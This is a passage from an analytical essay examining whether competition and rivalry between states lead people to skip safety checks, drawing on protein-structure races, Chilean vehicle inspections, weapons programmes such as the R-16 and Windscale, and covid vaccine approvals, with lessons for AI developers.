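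Teams usually don't know who else is working on their protein, so they hurry because of the competition they expect. Because Hill and Stein could not observe these expectations directly, they predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure. They reasoned that a protein with more predicted citations would attract more rivals. The predictions used only facts a team could have known before it started, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it.

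They used the archive to check this, counting a race whenever a second team had submitted a structure of the same or a very similar protein before the first team's became public. Proteins near the top of the predicted ranking (the 90th percentile) were in a race about 10% of the time, compared with about 6% for those near the bottom (the 10th percentile).

Teams took about two and a half months (11%) less to finish the high-ranked proteins, but the quality of their structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The quality index combines how much detail the data show, how well the model fits them and how many of its angles are physically implausible. Low quality can limit a structure's use in drug design. About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories were too coarse to meet a common standard for that work.

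Hill and Stein tested other explanations for the quality gap. One is that careless scientists are drawn to famous proteins. Among projects led by the same scientist, about three-quarters of the gap remained, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant. Another is that important proteins are harder to work on. Adjusting for the size of the protein, which strongly predicts difficulty, shrank the gap by only a tenth.

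Their best evidence comes from scientists who had less reason to race. Structural-genomics groups receive government money to map as many proteins as possible, and they publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. If important proteins were just harder to map, the quality of these groups' work should have dropped on them as much as everyone else's did, but it dropped much less. The difference between the two kinds of laboratory implies that competition lowered quality by about 0.4 standard deviations and saved more than four months. On obscure proteins, where few rivals were likely, both kinds of laboratory did about equally good work.

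Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and randomly told some that a rival team was very unlikely and others that one was almost certain. Those expecting a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. But they scored only 3.4% lower on an index of six planned precautions, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing code. Researchers in other fields, from ecology to optics, mostly answered similarly.

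Survey respondents may exaggerate how careful they are. But if their answers are roughly right, scientists can save a third of their time while keeping most of their checks, and an AI company that releases models faster hasn't necessarily cut its testing in proportion.

The loser of one of these races still gets some reward. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that a beaten team was only 2.6% less likely to publish its work, though it got less attention. Rivalry can apparently make people less careful even when coming second is still worthwhile. This matters for AI because it is unclear whether the winner of an AI race would take everything.

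Later teams redid many of the rushed structures and recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. AI developers can also correct many of their mistakes after release, but not if a model has already helped someone make a biological weapon.

### When a second inspector arrives

Vehicle inspection is a closer match in one respect, because competition might weaken a safety check. Many governments leave inspections to private companies. Drivers want their cars to pass, and most of the harm from a dirty exhaust falls on other people, so an inspector can win customers by being too lenient.

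In Chile, the government decides how many companies may inspect vehicles in each local market. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, used more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to study what happened when the government let a new company into a market. The companies already there became nearly 10 percentage points more likely to pass a vehicle. On the emissions test alone, the pass rate rose by about 5 points from 90%, so inspectors failed about half as many polluting vehicles as before.

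Air pollution in these markets rose by about 20%. Some of that increase might have come from growth in the number of vehicles, since the government mainly added inspectors where that number was growing. The pass rates are more convincing, because the analysis follows the same vehicles and companies over time.

Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new competitor opened. Companies knew about a year ahead that it was coming, and Barahona and colleagues suggest that the companies were building a reputation for easy passes. If so, expecting a rival was enough to make them loosen their checks. This matters for AI because governments and companies also react to rivals they expect to face later.

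Competition had no detectable effect on traffic accidents. One possible reason is that drivers who learn their brakes are bad have them repaired even if the car passes inspection, since they would be in any crash themselves.

Pass rates rose most where a station lost its monopoly, and further competitors added little. This may explain why *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found a much smaller effect in New York, where many stations already had rivals close by. In 28 million emissions tests, one more station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, which amounts to passing about one in every 100 cars that should fail. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. New stations, which had few customers, were more lenient under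 competition than established ones.

If AI is similar, competition from China may add little to the pressure American companies already put on one another, in which case better relations with China would relieve little of it. But the comparison is loose, because inspection stations compete by offering an easier test, while AI developers compete on how soon they release a model and how good it is. A foreign rival can also lead a government to change the rules, whereas another local inspection station will not.

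### How far this applies to states

The players in the online race were individuals who could earn a bonus of at most £5, so they had far less to lose than an AI company and no colleagues to restrain them. The field studies partly address this objection, because laboratories and inspection companies are organisations with reputations or licences at stake, and competition still made them less careful. But none of them was deciding whether to risk a catastrophe, and people might be much more cautious about that.

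In the online race, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a serious AI accident could hurt everyone. Race models predict that people take less care when harm is shared. The Chilean results fit this prediction, since pollution affecting the public rose while accidents did not detectably increase. The online race may therefore understate how much risk people would take when strangers share the danger, unless concern for those strangers holds them back.

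None of these studies varied the rival's nationality or introduced a threat from abroad. Fernández Domingos and Han recorded where their players came from, but the players never learned who their rivals were. The biologists faced professional rivals, and the inspectors faced commercial ones. The studies therefore provide evidence about competition, but only indirect evidence about hostility between states.

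The indirect evidence is still somewhat relevant. In race models, enmity reduces safety by making the difference between winning and losing matter more. A more valuable prize can do the same, and Hill and Stein found that scientists did worse work when there was more to win. A government that fears a hostile state might likewise accept less careful work, though it might also demand more testing.

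A modified version of the online race could begin to separate the effects of hostility and competition. Researchers could keep the prize and rules the same but randomly tell players that the rival company was from either their own country or a hostile one. If players who were told the rival was from a hostile country played Unsafe more often, hostility would be the likely reason, at least among members of the public playing for a few pounds.

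## Have weapons programmes skipped testing when states felt threatened?

People in weapons programmes often have a hostile government to fear, unlike the scientists who rushed to publish or the inspectors who passed dirty cars. The programmes also face less commercial pressure than AI companies, because the state that feels threatened usually orders the weapon, sets the deadline and decides which tests it must pass. If interstate tension makes anyone test less, the effect should be easiest to see in weapons programmes.

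| Case | Threat | Shortcut | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US missile interceptors, from 2002 | Long-range missiles from hostile states | Deployment before testing was complete | The president and the defence secretary | 12 interceptors delivered of a design that failed both its tests |
| Windscale reactors, 1950s | Falling behind the nuclear superpowers | Making tritium in reactors designed only for plutonium | The British government and site managers | A reactor fire that spread radioactive material |
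| Soviet R-16 missile, 1960 | The American Atlas missile | Repairs to a fuelled rocket | The State Commission and Marshal Nedelin | 60 to 150 deaths |
| US Navy in the western Pacific, 2015–2017 | Rising demand for missile defence and patrols | Sailing with expired certifications | The Seventh Fleet commander | Four accidents and 17 deaths |

### Interceptors first, tests later

In December 2002, President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin fielding a missile defence system in 2004. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described a threat from at least 25 countries that had, or were acquiring, missiles that could carry nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The main part of the system was a set of interceptors, rockets that would collide with incoming warheads in space.

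Normally, military commanders set requirements that a weapon must meet before the Pentagon tests and buys it. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld exempted the Missile Defense Agency from this rule, according to *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight*, a critique by the watchdog group POGO. POGO also complained that the Pentagon's chief independent tester lacked full access to the agency's test documents.

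In August 2000, the tester's office made 50 recommendations for improving the tests. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2004) found that the agency was acting on most of those about flight tests but would not finish many of them before the system entered service. For example, the agency planned five new regions for practising interceptions but would test only one by September 2004.

The agency met its deadline through concurrency, which means producing a system while still developing and testing it. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2012) lists reasons for doing this: to meet an urgent need, deliver technology before it becomes obsolete and keep a factory's workforce busy. But a test may reveal a fault in weapons that have already left the factory.

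This happened with an improved version of the interceptor. The agency committed to producing the new version in 2004, two years before even the original hit a target in a test. By the time it stopped production in 2011, it had received 12, and the new design had failed both its tests. Ten remained, and a programme official expected repairs to cost about $18 million each. The cost of the flight tests needed to confirm the design worked rose from $236 million to about $1 billion. Some of that increase was probably unavoidable, since engineers must fix and retest a faulty design whenever they find the fault. But the agency faced the repair costs because it had built the interceptors before testing the design.

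GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* found that the same agency proved the technology step by step for two weapons it was not about to deploy, an airborne laser and another type of interceptor. The agency did not do this for the system it had to field, which GAO attributed to time pressure. The comparison is good evidence because all three programmes belonged to one agency and faced much the same foreign threat. Fear of missiles shortened testing where it had led a president to set a deadline, but not in the other two programmes.

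It is harder to judge whether the deadline was a mistake. An unreliable interceptor might still stop a missile or discourage an attack, and no enemy attack has tested the system. But GAO also found in 2004 that decision makers in the Pentagon and Congress did not fully understand what the system could do, so they were not simply accepting a known risk in exchange for speed.

In 2012, after the original deadline had passed, the agency was still starting production before it had finished testing, partly to meet a new deadline for defending Europe. GAO warned that early production creates pressure to continue, because stopping would leave factories idle. That pressure would exist even if the foreign threat disappeared.

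### The Windscale fire

The two reactors at Windscale, in north-west England, made plutonium for Britain's first atomic bomb, and their managers were in a hurry from the start. In 1950 they decided to improve one reactor by trimming metal from the fins of its fuel cartridges. According to Lowry (2017), there was no time in the schedule to send the cartridges back to the workshop, so staff trimmed them on site.

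After the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in March 1954, the British government wanted one too. Daxue Sun writes that the government pressed Windscale to make tritium for the bomb in reactors designed only for plutonium. In October 1957 the core of one reactor caught fire. Radioactive material spread over the countryside, and the authorities confiscated milk from 200 square miles, according to EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*.

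It is less clear that the tritium programme caused the fire. The fire began during a routine heating of the reactor's graphite, which operators had to carry out regardless of what the reactor was making. The production drive may have made the accident more likely or more serious, but no identifiable safety test was cancelled to save time.

Britain was hurrying to win the respect of its American ally as well as to arm against the Soviet Union. In Sun's account, Winston Churchill wanted to restore Britain's special relationship with the Americans and saw the bomb as a way to influence them.

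The official inquiry was not well placed to settle the matter. Its committee interviewed 37 people and examined 73 exhibits in nine days, according to the abstract of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. But its chairman, William Penney, also directed Britain's atomic weapons research, which needed the tritium. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the report, which stayed secret for decades.

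### A rocket that could not wait

The Soviet Union had more reason to fear being behind, because it really was losing the missile race. Its R-16 missile was meant as a response to the American Atlas, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*.

Crews moved the first R-16 to its launch pad on 21 October 1960 and began filling it with toxic, corrosive propellants. They then found electrical faults. The State Commission in charge of the launch chose to have the faults repaired while the rocket was fuelled, even though this was the riskier option, according to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute.

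On 24 October the commission was supposed to watch the launch from 800 metres away. When it was delayed by another half-hour, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who headed the programme, had a driver take him to the pad to find out why. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* suggests that he was feeling pressure from Moscow. An engine in the rocket's second stage ignited early and blew up the fuel tanks below it. Nedelin died along with many of the workers, and The Space Review puts the death toll at between 60 and 150.

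Of the four cases, this one shows most clearly that people with authority knowingly took a dangerous shortcut, but they may have done it to meet a holiday. According to *Nedelin Disaster*, Nedelin and the chief designer hoped to please Nikita Khrushchev with a launch before 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. The Soviet rocket designer Boris Chertok, whose history Smithsonian magazine cites, wrote that the project was ahead of schedule. Rivalry with the United States explains why the Soviet Union wanted the missile, but it does much less to explain why the launch couldn't wait until the middle of November.

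In *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster*, Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2015) propose that the main factor contributing to the disaster was flawed safety management, which came from cultural and political values. If they are right, the same officials might have taken similar risks with a civilian rocket.

### Ships with expired certificates

In 2017, three US warships collided with other vessels in the western Pacific and a fourth ran aground. Seventeen sailors died. The Navy normally certifies crews in skills such as seamanship and air warfare before sending them on missions. Its records cover these certifications over a period when demand for the ships was growing.

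From 2015, commanders wanted more ships at sea for missile defence, exercises and "presence" missions, which show allies and rivals that the Navy is nearby. The Seventh Fleet's cruisers and destroyers averaged 116 days under way in 2015 and 162 in 2016, according to the Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017). *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), GAO testimony to the Senate, reports that the share of expired certifications among cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan rose from 7% in January 2015 to 37% in June 2017.

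A ship with an expired certification could still sail if it had a plan for managing the risk. The Navy's reviewers found that nearly every ship based in Japan had such a plan, but that the plans had become a formality. In almost all of them, the stated cause was a lack of time for training and the remedy was to reschedule it. The Seventh Fleet commander, who assigned the missions and needed ships for them, also had the authority to use uncertified ones.

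Among the four cases, these figures are the best evidence that foreign demands can erode safety checks, because they cover the same fleet before and after the demands grew. However, they do not establish that the missing checks caused the accidents. All four ships had valid navigation certificates, but their surface warfare certification had lapsed nine to 17 months earlier. That certification would have partly tested how well the bridge worked with the combat information centre, where sailors track other ships.

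The navigation certificate was a weak check. Assessors relied on checklists, and a crew could pass even if the two teams worked badly together. Keeping every certificate up to date might therefore have prevented fewer accidents than readers would infer from the figures.

Money mattered too. The Navy had 333 ships in 1998 and 277 in 2017, but kept about 100 deployed throughout, so each ship had to do more. It had also cut crews in the early 2000s to save on pay, and Pendleton reported that some sailors were working more than 100 hours a week. A larger fleet could have met the same foreign threat with more time for training. The public version of the Navy's review leaves details of the new missions to a classified appendix, so it is hard to say how much of the demand came from any particular rival.

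### Was the software to blame?

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, gives another explanation for the deadliest of the 2017 accidents, blaming touch-screen controls that the Navy had bought without enough advice from the people who would use them. Sailors on the USS John S. McCain thought their steering had failed, but they had accidentally transferred it to another console. In the confusion the ship turned into the path of an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. The Navy announced the contract for the controls in 2008, long before its Pacific missions surged.

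Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, uses the McCain and three other cases to compare three theories of military accidents. According to normal accidents theory, failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. According to high reliability theory, experienced, safety-minded organisations can prevent them. Ding's own theory is that the causes lie earlier, in how the Pentagon buys software. The Pentagon often settles the requirements at the start and lets users try the product only near the end, when changing it is slow and expensive.

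In one of these cases, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. An engineer with combat experience had urged the contractor in the 1970s to display how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. The finished system had no such display, and the crew reported that the climbing airliner was descending.

Ding also includes a success, the flight-planning software used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The US Air Force flew out most of the more than 120,000 evacuees in a chaotic 17-day operation, and the software had trouble handling the number of flights. The developers were in close contact with users and installed fixes within 12 hours. The software performed safely despite the extreme urgency. This was only one mission, though, and a planning error would probably have sent an aircraft to the wrong place rather than shot one down.

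If Ding is right, slow and rigid procurement can cause accidents even without pressure from a foreign rival. AI companies may have this problem less, since they revise their products continually and learn quickly from users. But Ding cautions that continuous updating may not suit systems such as nuclear command and control, where a single failure could be disastrous.

The theory does not rule out haste as a cause. Ding cites an earlier GAO finding that the Army pushed the Patriot air-defence missile into production although tests had revealed major problems, which is the danger of concurrency. In 2003, Patriot batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq, a quarter of their engagements. The McCain's touch screens also can't explain the other accidents of 2017. On the USS Fitzgerald, for example, the crew failed to keep track of an approaching container ship. Ding does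 not compare tense periods with calm ones, so these cases don't show whether foreign threats make bad procurement worse.

### When waiting costs lives

Less testing can be the right choice. In 2007, when roadside bombs were killing American troops in Iraq, Defense Secretary Robert Gates read that a mine-resistant vehicle with a V-shaped hull, known as an MRAP, was saving Marines' lives. Earlier attempts to buy more of the vehicles had stalled in the bureaucracy. Gates made them the Pentagon's highest purchasing priority. According to Defense News (2016), the MRAP was the first major US military purchase since the Second World War to go from decision to production in less than a year.

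When militaries need equipment urgently, they save time by requiring less of it and doing several steps at once. In a vehicle purchase that GAO described in 2009, the Pentagon set minimal requirements and used only proven technology. It hired nine suppliers, promising to buy at least four vehicles from each, and tested the vehicles while factories were building more. By mid-2008, troops had about 6,600 of the more than 15,000 vehicles that the Pentagon planned to buy, according to GAO. Later tests confirmed that the vehicles protected their crews, but also revealed mechanical weaknesses that could leave the vehicles stranded.

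GAO called the approach successful. According to a 2007 speech in the Congressional Record, roadside bombs had killed 309 Americans so far that year, and 207 to 247 of them would have survived in MRAPs. This estimate comes from an advocate and is probably too high. But even if MRAPs would have saved only a quarter of the lower number, or about 52 people in roughly half a year, withholding them from everyone for another month of testing would have led to eight or nine more deaths. The extra testing would have had to prevent at least that many deaths to be worthwhile.

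The case for rushing the trucks was strong because people were already dying, the hull was known to work, and a defect would endanger a few crews at a time until mechanics could fix it. The case for rushing the missile interceptors was weaker because the attack was hypothetical and the technology was immature. A new AI model is more like the interceptors, since its developers can't fully predict what it will do. It could also harm far more people than a faulty truck.

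### Tighter checks during the Cold War

Hostility between states doesn't always weaken safety checks. On 10 April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis, the USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarines, sank off Massachusetts with 129 people on board. The U.S. Navy immediately restricted how deep all its submarines could dive until it understood the cause, even though this made them less useful against the Soviet Union.

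According to the Naval Submarine League, the Navy ordered a court of inquiry that night and soon afterwards set up a design review board and a submarine safety programme. Under the programme, known as SUBSAFE, the Navy checks the parts of a submarine that keep water out and help it surface in an emergency. The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since, according to NAVSEA, the command that runs the programme. The USS Scorpion, lost in 1968, was not certified. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia named SUBSAFE as one of three programmes that could be models for NASA.

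SUBSAFE may have succeeded partly because sailors and their commanders share the danger, which gives the Navy a strong reason to prevent accidents. But Nedelin was not careful even though he was standing beside his own rocket.

A better explanation may be who controls the checks. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), Sullivan told Congress that an engineering office within NAVSEA was the authority for SUBSAFE's technical requirements. That office does not send submarines on missions. In the Pacific, by contrast, the commander who needed ships could also accept their expired certificates, and the Navy's reviewers warned that this arrangement would probably keep producing poorly trained crews. Foreign pressure may do most damage when the person who must meet the deadline can also waive the test. A few cases can't establish this, but it would explain why the last two directors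 of the Pentagon's independent test office, writing in War on the Rocks, object to its recent loss of experienced staff.

SUBSAFE also offers only limited reassurance, because the Navy created it after 129 people died. The Navy could recover from losing one submarine and change its rules for the rest. If the first serious failure of an AI system were bad enough, developers might not get the chance to make later systems safer.

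### Failures without an enemy

People write inquiries and histories about disasters, so a search for skipped tests mostly finds tests whose absence mattered. Suppose 100 programmes skip a test while their governments feel threatened, another 100 skip one in calmer times, and five in each group end in disaster. Threats have then had no effect, but a historian who collected only the disasters from tense years would still have five convincing stories. To measure the effect, someone would also need to count the programmes that went well, and how many programmes skipped tests in each period.

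Safety failures under interstate tension need to be compared with failures in calmer periods, because programmes also fail when tension is low. NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, more than a decade after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Ding notes that NASA's contractors have used short-term fixes to avoid delays, leaving hazards unaddressed. In a weapons programme, observers might blame the same behaviour on a foreign rival. Slow programmes also fail. The Air Force hired Lockheed Martin in 2006 to modernise its planning software, but a decade later the developers still had little contact with users, and the Air Force replaced the programme.

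Shortages of money can also have much the same effect as a threat. A second U.S. Navy review after the 2017 accidents examined budget trade-offs and the Navy's culture, as well as the rising threat from other powers. It found that crews had departed from accepted standards for so long that this had become normal. Once that has happened, the lower standards could persist even if relations with a rival improve.

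The interceptors and the Pacific fleet remain the most useful cases because each allows a comparison that does not depend on finding a disaster. But in both, the government that felt threatened could impose a deadline on its own agency or fleet, whereas American AI companies mostly choose when to release their models. These cases therefore give more reason to worry about AI that a government orders for a particular date than about a chatbot that a company sells to the public.

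## Have medicines been approved with less testing in crises and national contests?

Private companies develop most new medicines, but they generally can't sell one until a government regulator accepts its test results. The history of medicine therefore includes many cases where people outside the company controlled a required check while a crisis or a foreign rival gave everyone a reason to hurry.

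Researchers normally test a vaccine on people in three phases. In phase 1 they give it to a few dozen volunteers to look for obvious harm. In phase 2 they give it to several hundred and measure the immune response. In phase 3 they give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and count how many in each group fall ill. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally wants at least six months of safety follow-up before it licenses a vaccine, according to two of its officials (Krause and Gruber, 2020, *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*).

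In a declared emergency, the FDA can authorise a product it has not licensed. The legal test is lenient and requires a reasonable belief that the product may work, known and potential benefits that outweigh its risks, and no adequate approved alternative.

The FDA asked for much more evidence than the law did for covid vaccines, which millions of healthy people would take. Its *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2021), which updates guidance from October 2020, sets a minimum efficacy of 50% in a phase 3 trial. The FDA also asked researchers to follow at least half the participants for two months or more after the last dose.

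### One virus, three answers

Russia, China and the United States all faced the same virus in 2020, but they began using vaccines after very different amounts of testing.

| Vaccine | First use outside trials | Testing by then | Reported efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik V (Russia) | Approved 11 August 2020 | 76 volunteers | 91.6%, published in February 2021 |
| Sinopharm (China) | Emergency use from 22 July 2020 | Early trials, with large ones just beginning | 79% in China and 86% in the United Arab Emirates |
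| Pfizer-BioNTech (United States) | Authorised 11 December 2020 | About 44,000 participants | 95%, known before authorisation |

When President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had approved the world's first covid vaccine, its developers had tested it in only two early trials (Scientific American, *Russia’s Fast-Track Coronavirus Vaccine Draws Outrage over Safety*). An association of organisations that run international drug trials in Russia had urged the government to wait for more tests (The Moscow Times, *Russia Presses on With Coronavirus Vaccine Registration Despite Safety Concerns*, 2020).

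The large trial of Russia's Sputnik vaccine recruited participants between September and November, according to *Russian Sputnik vaccine reports 91% efficacy at 21 days* (Collins, 2021). *A Comprehensive Review about the Molecular Structure of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* reports that 16 of 14,964 vaccinated people caught covid, compared with 62 of 4,902 who received a placebo.

The vaccine Russia approved early apparently worked, but it could easily have failed. The German company CureVac also had a promising vaccine, based on the same general technology as Pfizer's, but its trial of about 40,000 people found an efficacy of only 48%. A government that had approved that vaccine after the early trials would have given millions of people weak protection.

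Sputnik V's results are also less certain than Pfizer's. In 2021, scientists wrote to The Lancet about "data discrepancies" in the trial reports. The developer, the Gamaleya Institute, disputed the criticism (The Moscow Times, *In Letter to The Lancet, Scientists Question 'Very Peculiar' Sputnik V Results*, 2021). The developers never published the phase 3 protocol or final results, according to PLOS. The World Health Organization suspended its approval process for the vaccine after inspectors found problems at a Russian factory (The Moscow Times, 2021).

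Approving the vaccine early gained Russia little time. Some health workers received it in the autumn, but Moscow began mass vaccination only on 5 December, three days before Britain and nine before the United States.

China began giving vaccines to groups such as medical staff and border officials in July and disclosed this a month later, according to *Willingness to receive future COVID-19 vaccines following the COVID-19 epidemic in Shanghai*. By the end of November it had given more than 1.5 million doses, according to *The COVID-19 pandemic in BRICS*. *Status Report on COVID-19 Vaccines Development* reports that Sinopharm's later results were good. Another Chinese vaccine, CoronaVac, was 50% effective in a Brazilian trial and 91% effective in a Turkish one. *Potential Therapeutic Targets and Vaccine Development for SARS-CoV-2/COVID-19 Pandemic Management* attributes the gap partly to differences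 in trial design.

### Fear of the virus, or of coming second?

The severity of the emergency did not determine how much testing governments skipped. The United States had more reported covid cases and deaths than any other country, but it waited the longest of the three to approve a vaccine. China had so few infections by July that its companies had to run their large trials abroad. China said it started early so that cities could keep working if the virus returned.

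National rivalry is a more plausible explanation for Russia. The Moscow Times' *‘World’s First’ Coronavirus Vaccine* (2020) noted that the vaccine was named after the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957, ahead of the Americans. But wanting to be first is different from interstate tension. An American vaccine would not have threatened Russia, and might have helped it. Money may also have mattered. The head of a Russian state-backed fund said that 20 countries had asked to buy a billion doses.

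Countries may also authorise medicines early for reasons other than rivalry. In January 2021, when it was already too late to be the first country with a COVID-19 vaccine, India authorised its own, Covaxin, while a trial of about 25,000 people was still running.

The countries also differed in who controlled approval. Russia's health ministry registered Sputnik V and, according to *Vaccine Development against COVID-19*, was also a sponsor of its development. Similarly, in the Seventh Fleet, the commander who needed ships could also accept their expired certificates. The comparison covers only three countries, which also differ in many other ways, so it can't show how much each of these explanations contributed.

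### How the FDA kept its two months

The FDA was under heavy pressure too, though mainly because of an election. In September 2020 it sent the White House draft guidance that would rule out authorising a vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, later told a House of Representatives panel, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, that the White House had objected to the two months of follow-up. He said he had resisted changing the text because the press would find out and public confidence would fall.

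On 6 October, while the guidance was still held up, the FDA included the two-month standard in briefing papers for a public meeting of its outside advisers. It did not ask the White House for permission. Later that day, the White House chief of staff told Hahn that the guidance was approved. The congressional panel investigating the Republican administration had a Democratic majority, but *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*, by the trade journalist Mezher (2020), gave much the same account at the time.

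The two-month period was a compromise. Krause and Gruber explained that harmful reactions plausibly linked to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, so two months would catch most of them. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that one of the FDA's advisers asked whether this was "a little short", since the World Health Organization had proposed three months.

The companies also resisted publicly. On 8 September the chief executives of nine competing vaccine developers, including Pfizer and Moderna, promised to seek approval only after a phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. Dyer points out in *Covid-19* that they could still file before a trial's scheduled end and did not promise to publish their data. They probably gave up little by making the pledge, because the FDA was unlikely to accept less evidence. But it made it more embarrassing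 for any one company to seek approval without that evidence.

The companies had a commercial reason to be careful. Dyer cites a poll in which 78% of Americans worried that politics was driving vaccine approval. People won't take a vaccine they distrust, so a company that skipped the large trial might have filed first and still lost the market. In race-model terms, cutting safety would not have raised its chance of winning.

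The FDA sometimes gave in to pressure. In March 2020 it authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for covid patients, and in June it withdrew the authorisation because the drug didn't work and might be harmful. In August it authorised blood plasma from recovered patients the day before the Republican convention, after President Trump had complained about delays. Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner, overstated the evidence for plasma and had to apologise.

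The agency was therefore firmer about vaccines than about treatments in the same year and under the same president. It had published an efficacy threshold for vaccines in June, before anyone knew the results, so any retreat would have been obvious. Large companies were also staking their reputations on the vaccines. Part of the difference was justified, since a dying patient can reasonably accept more uncertainty than a healthy person.

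Fear of lawsuits can't explain the companies' caution, because the US government had shielded them from most liability for covid vaccines since early 2020.

### What Warp Speed did in parallel

Operation Warp Speed, a US programme announced in May 2020, paid companies to develop and produce covid vaccines. Companies normally wait for trial results before they make a vaccine in bulk, because they would have to throw away the doses if the vaccine failed. The government removed much of that risk. It agreed in July to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorised them, and in August to pay Moderna about $1.5 billion for the same number.

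Companies then made doses while the trials were still running. They also overlapped the phases, starting the large trials as soon as early results looked good enough. The FDA reviewed data as they arrived. Shorter waits between steps accounted for most of the time saved.

Follow-up was the step that got shorter, from the usual six months to about two, but the trials were unusually large. Pfizer planned for 30,000 participants and then expanded to 44,000, according to Roll Call, whereas the FDA's usual minimum is about 3,000 vaccinated people.

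The epidemic also made testing faster. A vaccine trial can end once enough participants have fallen ill. In Pfizer's trial, 170 did within a few months, 162 of them in the placebo group. If the virus had been a tenth as common, collecting that many cases would have taken about ten times as long. AI developers can't expect an emergency to speed up their tests in this way.

Warp Speed resembles the American missile interceptors, which the Pentagon also bought before it had finished testing them. But the military put the interceptors into service, while the vaccine doses stayed in storage until the FDA had seen the trial results. If a vaccine had failed, the government would have lost money without endangering anyone. An AI company could likewise build data centres and line up customers while it tests a model, as long as it is willing to keep those customers waiting if the model fails.

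Even a full-sized trial misses rare harms. In April 2021, US regulators paused use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six of about 6.8 million recipients developed an unusual and dangerous type of blood clot. At that rate, the expected number of cases among the roughly 22,000 people who received the vaccine in its main trial was 0.02. Regulators found the problem only because they kept monitoring the vaccine after its release.

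### The epidemic that never came

In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of swine flu, and health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Manufacturers tested the vaccine on about 5,000 people. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so in August Congress made the federal government responsible for any lawsuits.

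More than 40 million people received the vaccine in about ten weeks, starting in October, but the expected pandemic never came. The government stopped the campaign in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in all.

More testing would probably not have prevented this. A trial that vaccinated 5,000 people had about a 5% chance of including even one such case, and one that vaccinated 22,000 would have had about a 20% chance. The more avoidable mistake was to use the vaccine before the epidemic had appeared, when officials could have stored the doses and waited. Neustadt and Fineberg, in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), criticised officials for treating the production and use of the vaccine as a single decision.

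No foreign rival was involved, so fear of a disease can be enough to make a government hurry. The insurers' refusal could have prompted officials to reconsider, but Congress took over the risk. Liability may be a poor safeguard in an emergency because a government in a hurry can remove it, and the US government also shielded vaccine makers in 2020.

### A pill against nerve gas

The Gulf War waiver involved a hostile state more directly than any of the vaccine decisions. In late 1990, American troops were preparing to fight Iraq, which had used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s. The Pentagon wanted to give the troops pyridostigmine bromide, a pill meant to make nerve gas treatment more effective, and a vaccine against botulinum toxin. The FDA had not approved either product for these uses.

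The law normally requires informed consent from anyone who takes an experimental medicine. In December 1990 the FDA issued a rule that allowed it to waive consent for troops in combat, and then waived it for both products. About 250,000 troops took the pills and about 8,000 received the vaccine, although commanders eventually made the vaccine voluntary.

The FDA waived the requirement to get consent, but it didn't waive a trial. Researchers couldn't ethically expose volunteers to nerve gas to see whether the pills worked, and doctors had already prescribed the drug for a muscle disease for decades. If Iraq had used gas, waiting for better evidence might have led to many deaths. But the military kept poor records of who had taken what, even though the FDA had made record-keeping a condition of the waiver.

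A federal advisory committee concluded in 2008 that the pills were one cause of the chronic illness that many veterans developed, but Institute of Medicine panels judged the evidence insufficient. Better records might have settled the question, and keeping them would not have delayed the war. In 1998 Congress decided that only the president could waive the requirement for troops' consent, which took the decision away from both the Pentagon and the FDA.

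### Deadlines without an enemy

Ordinary deadlines can also weaken a safety review. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and in return the agency aims to decide on each application within a set time. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before their deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times.

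That figure is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) because companies withdraw few drugs. FDA staff also disputed the data. A 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues, which also counted safety warnings, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before their deadlines. But difficult applications take longer to review, so the FDA tends to decide them near the deadline, which could explain part of the pattern.

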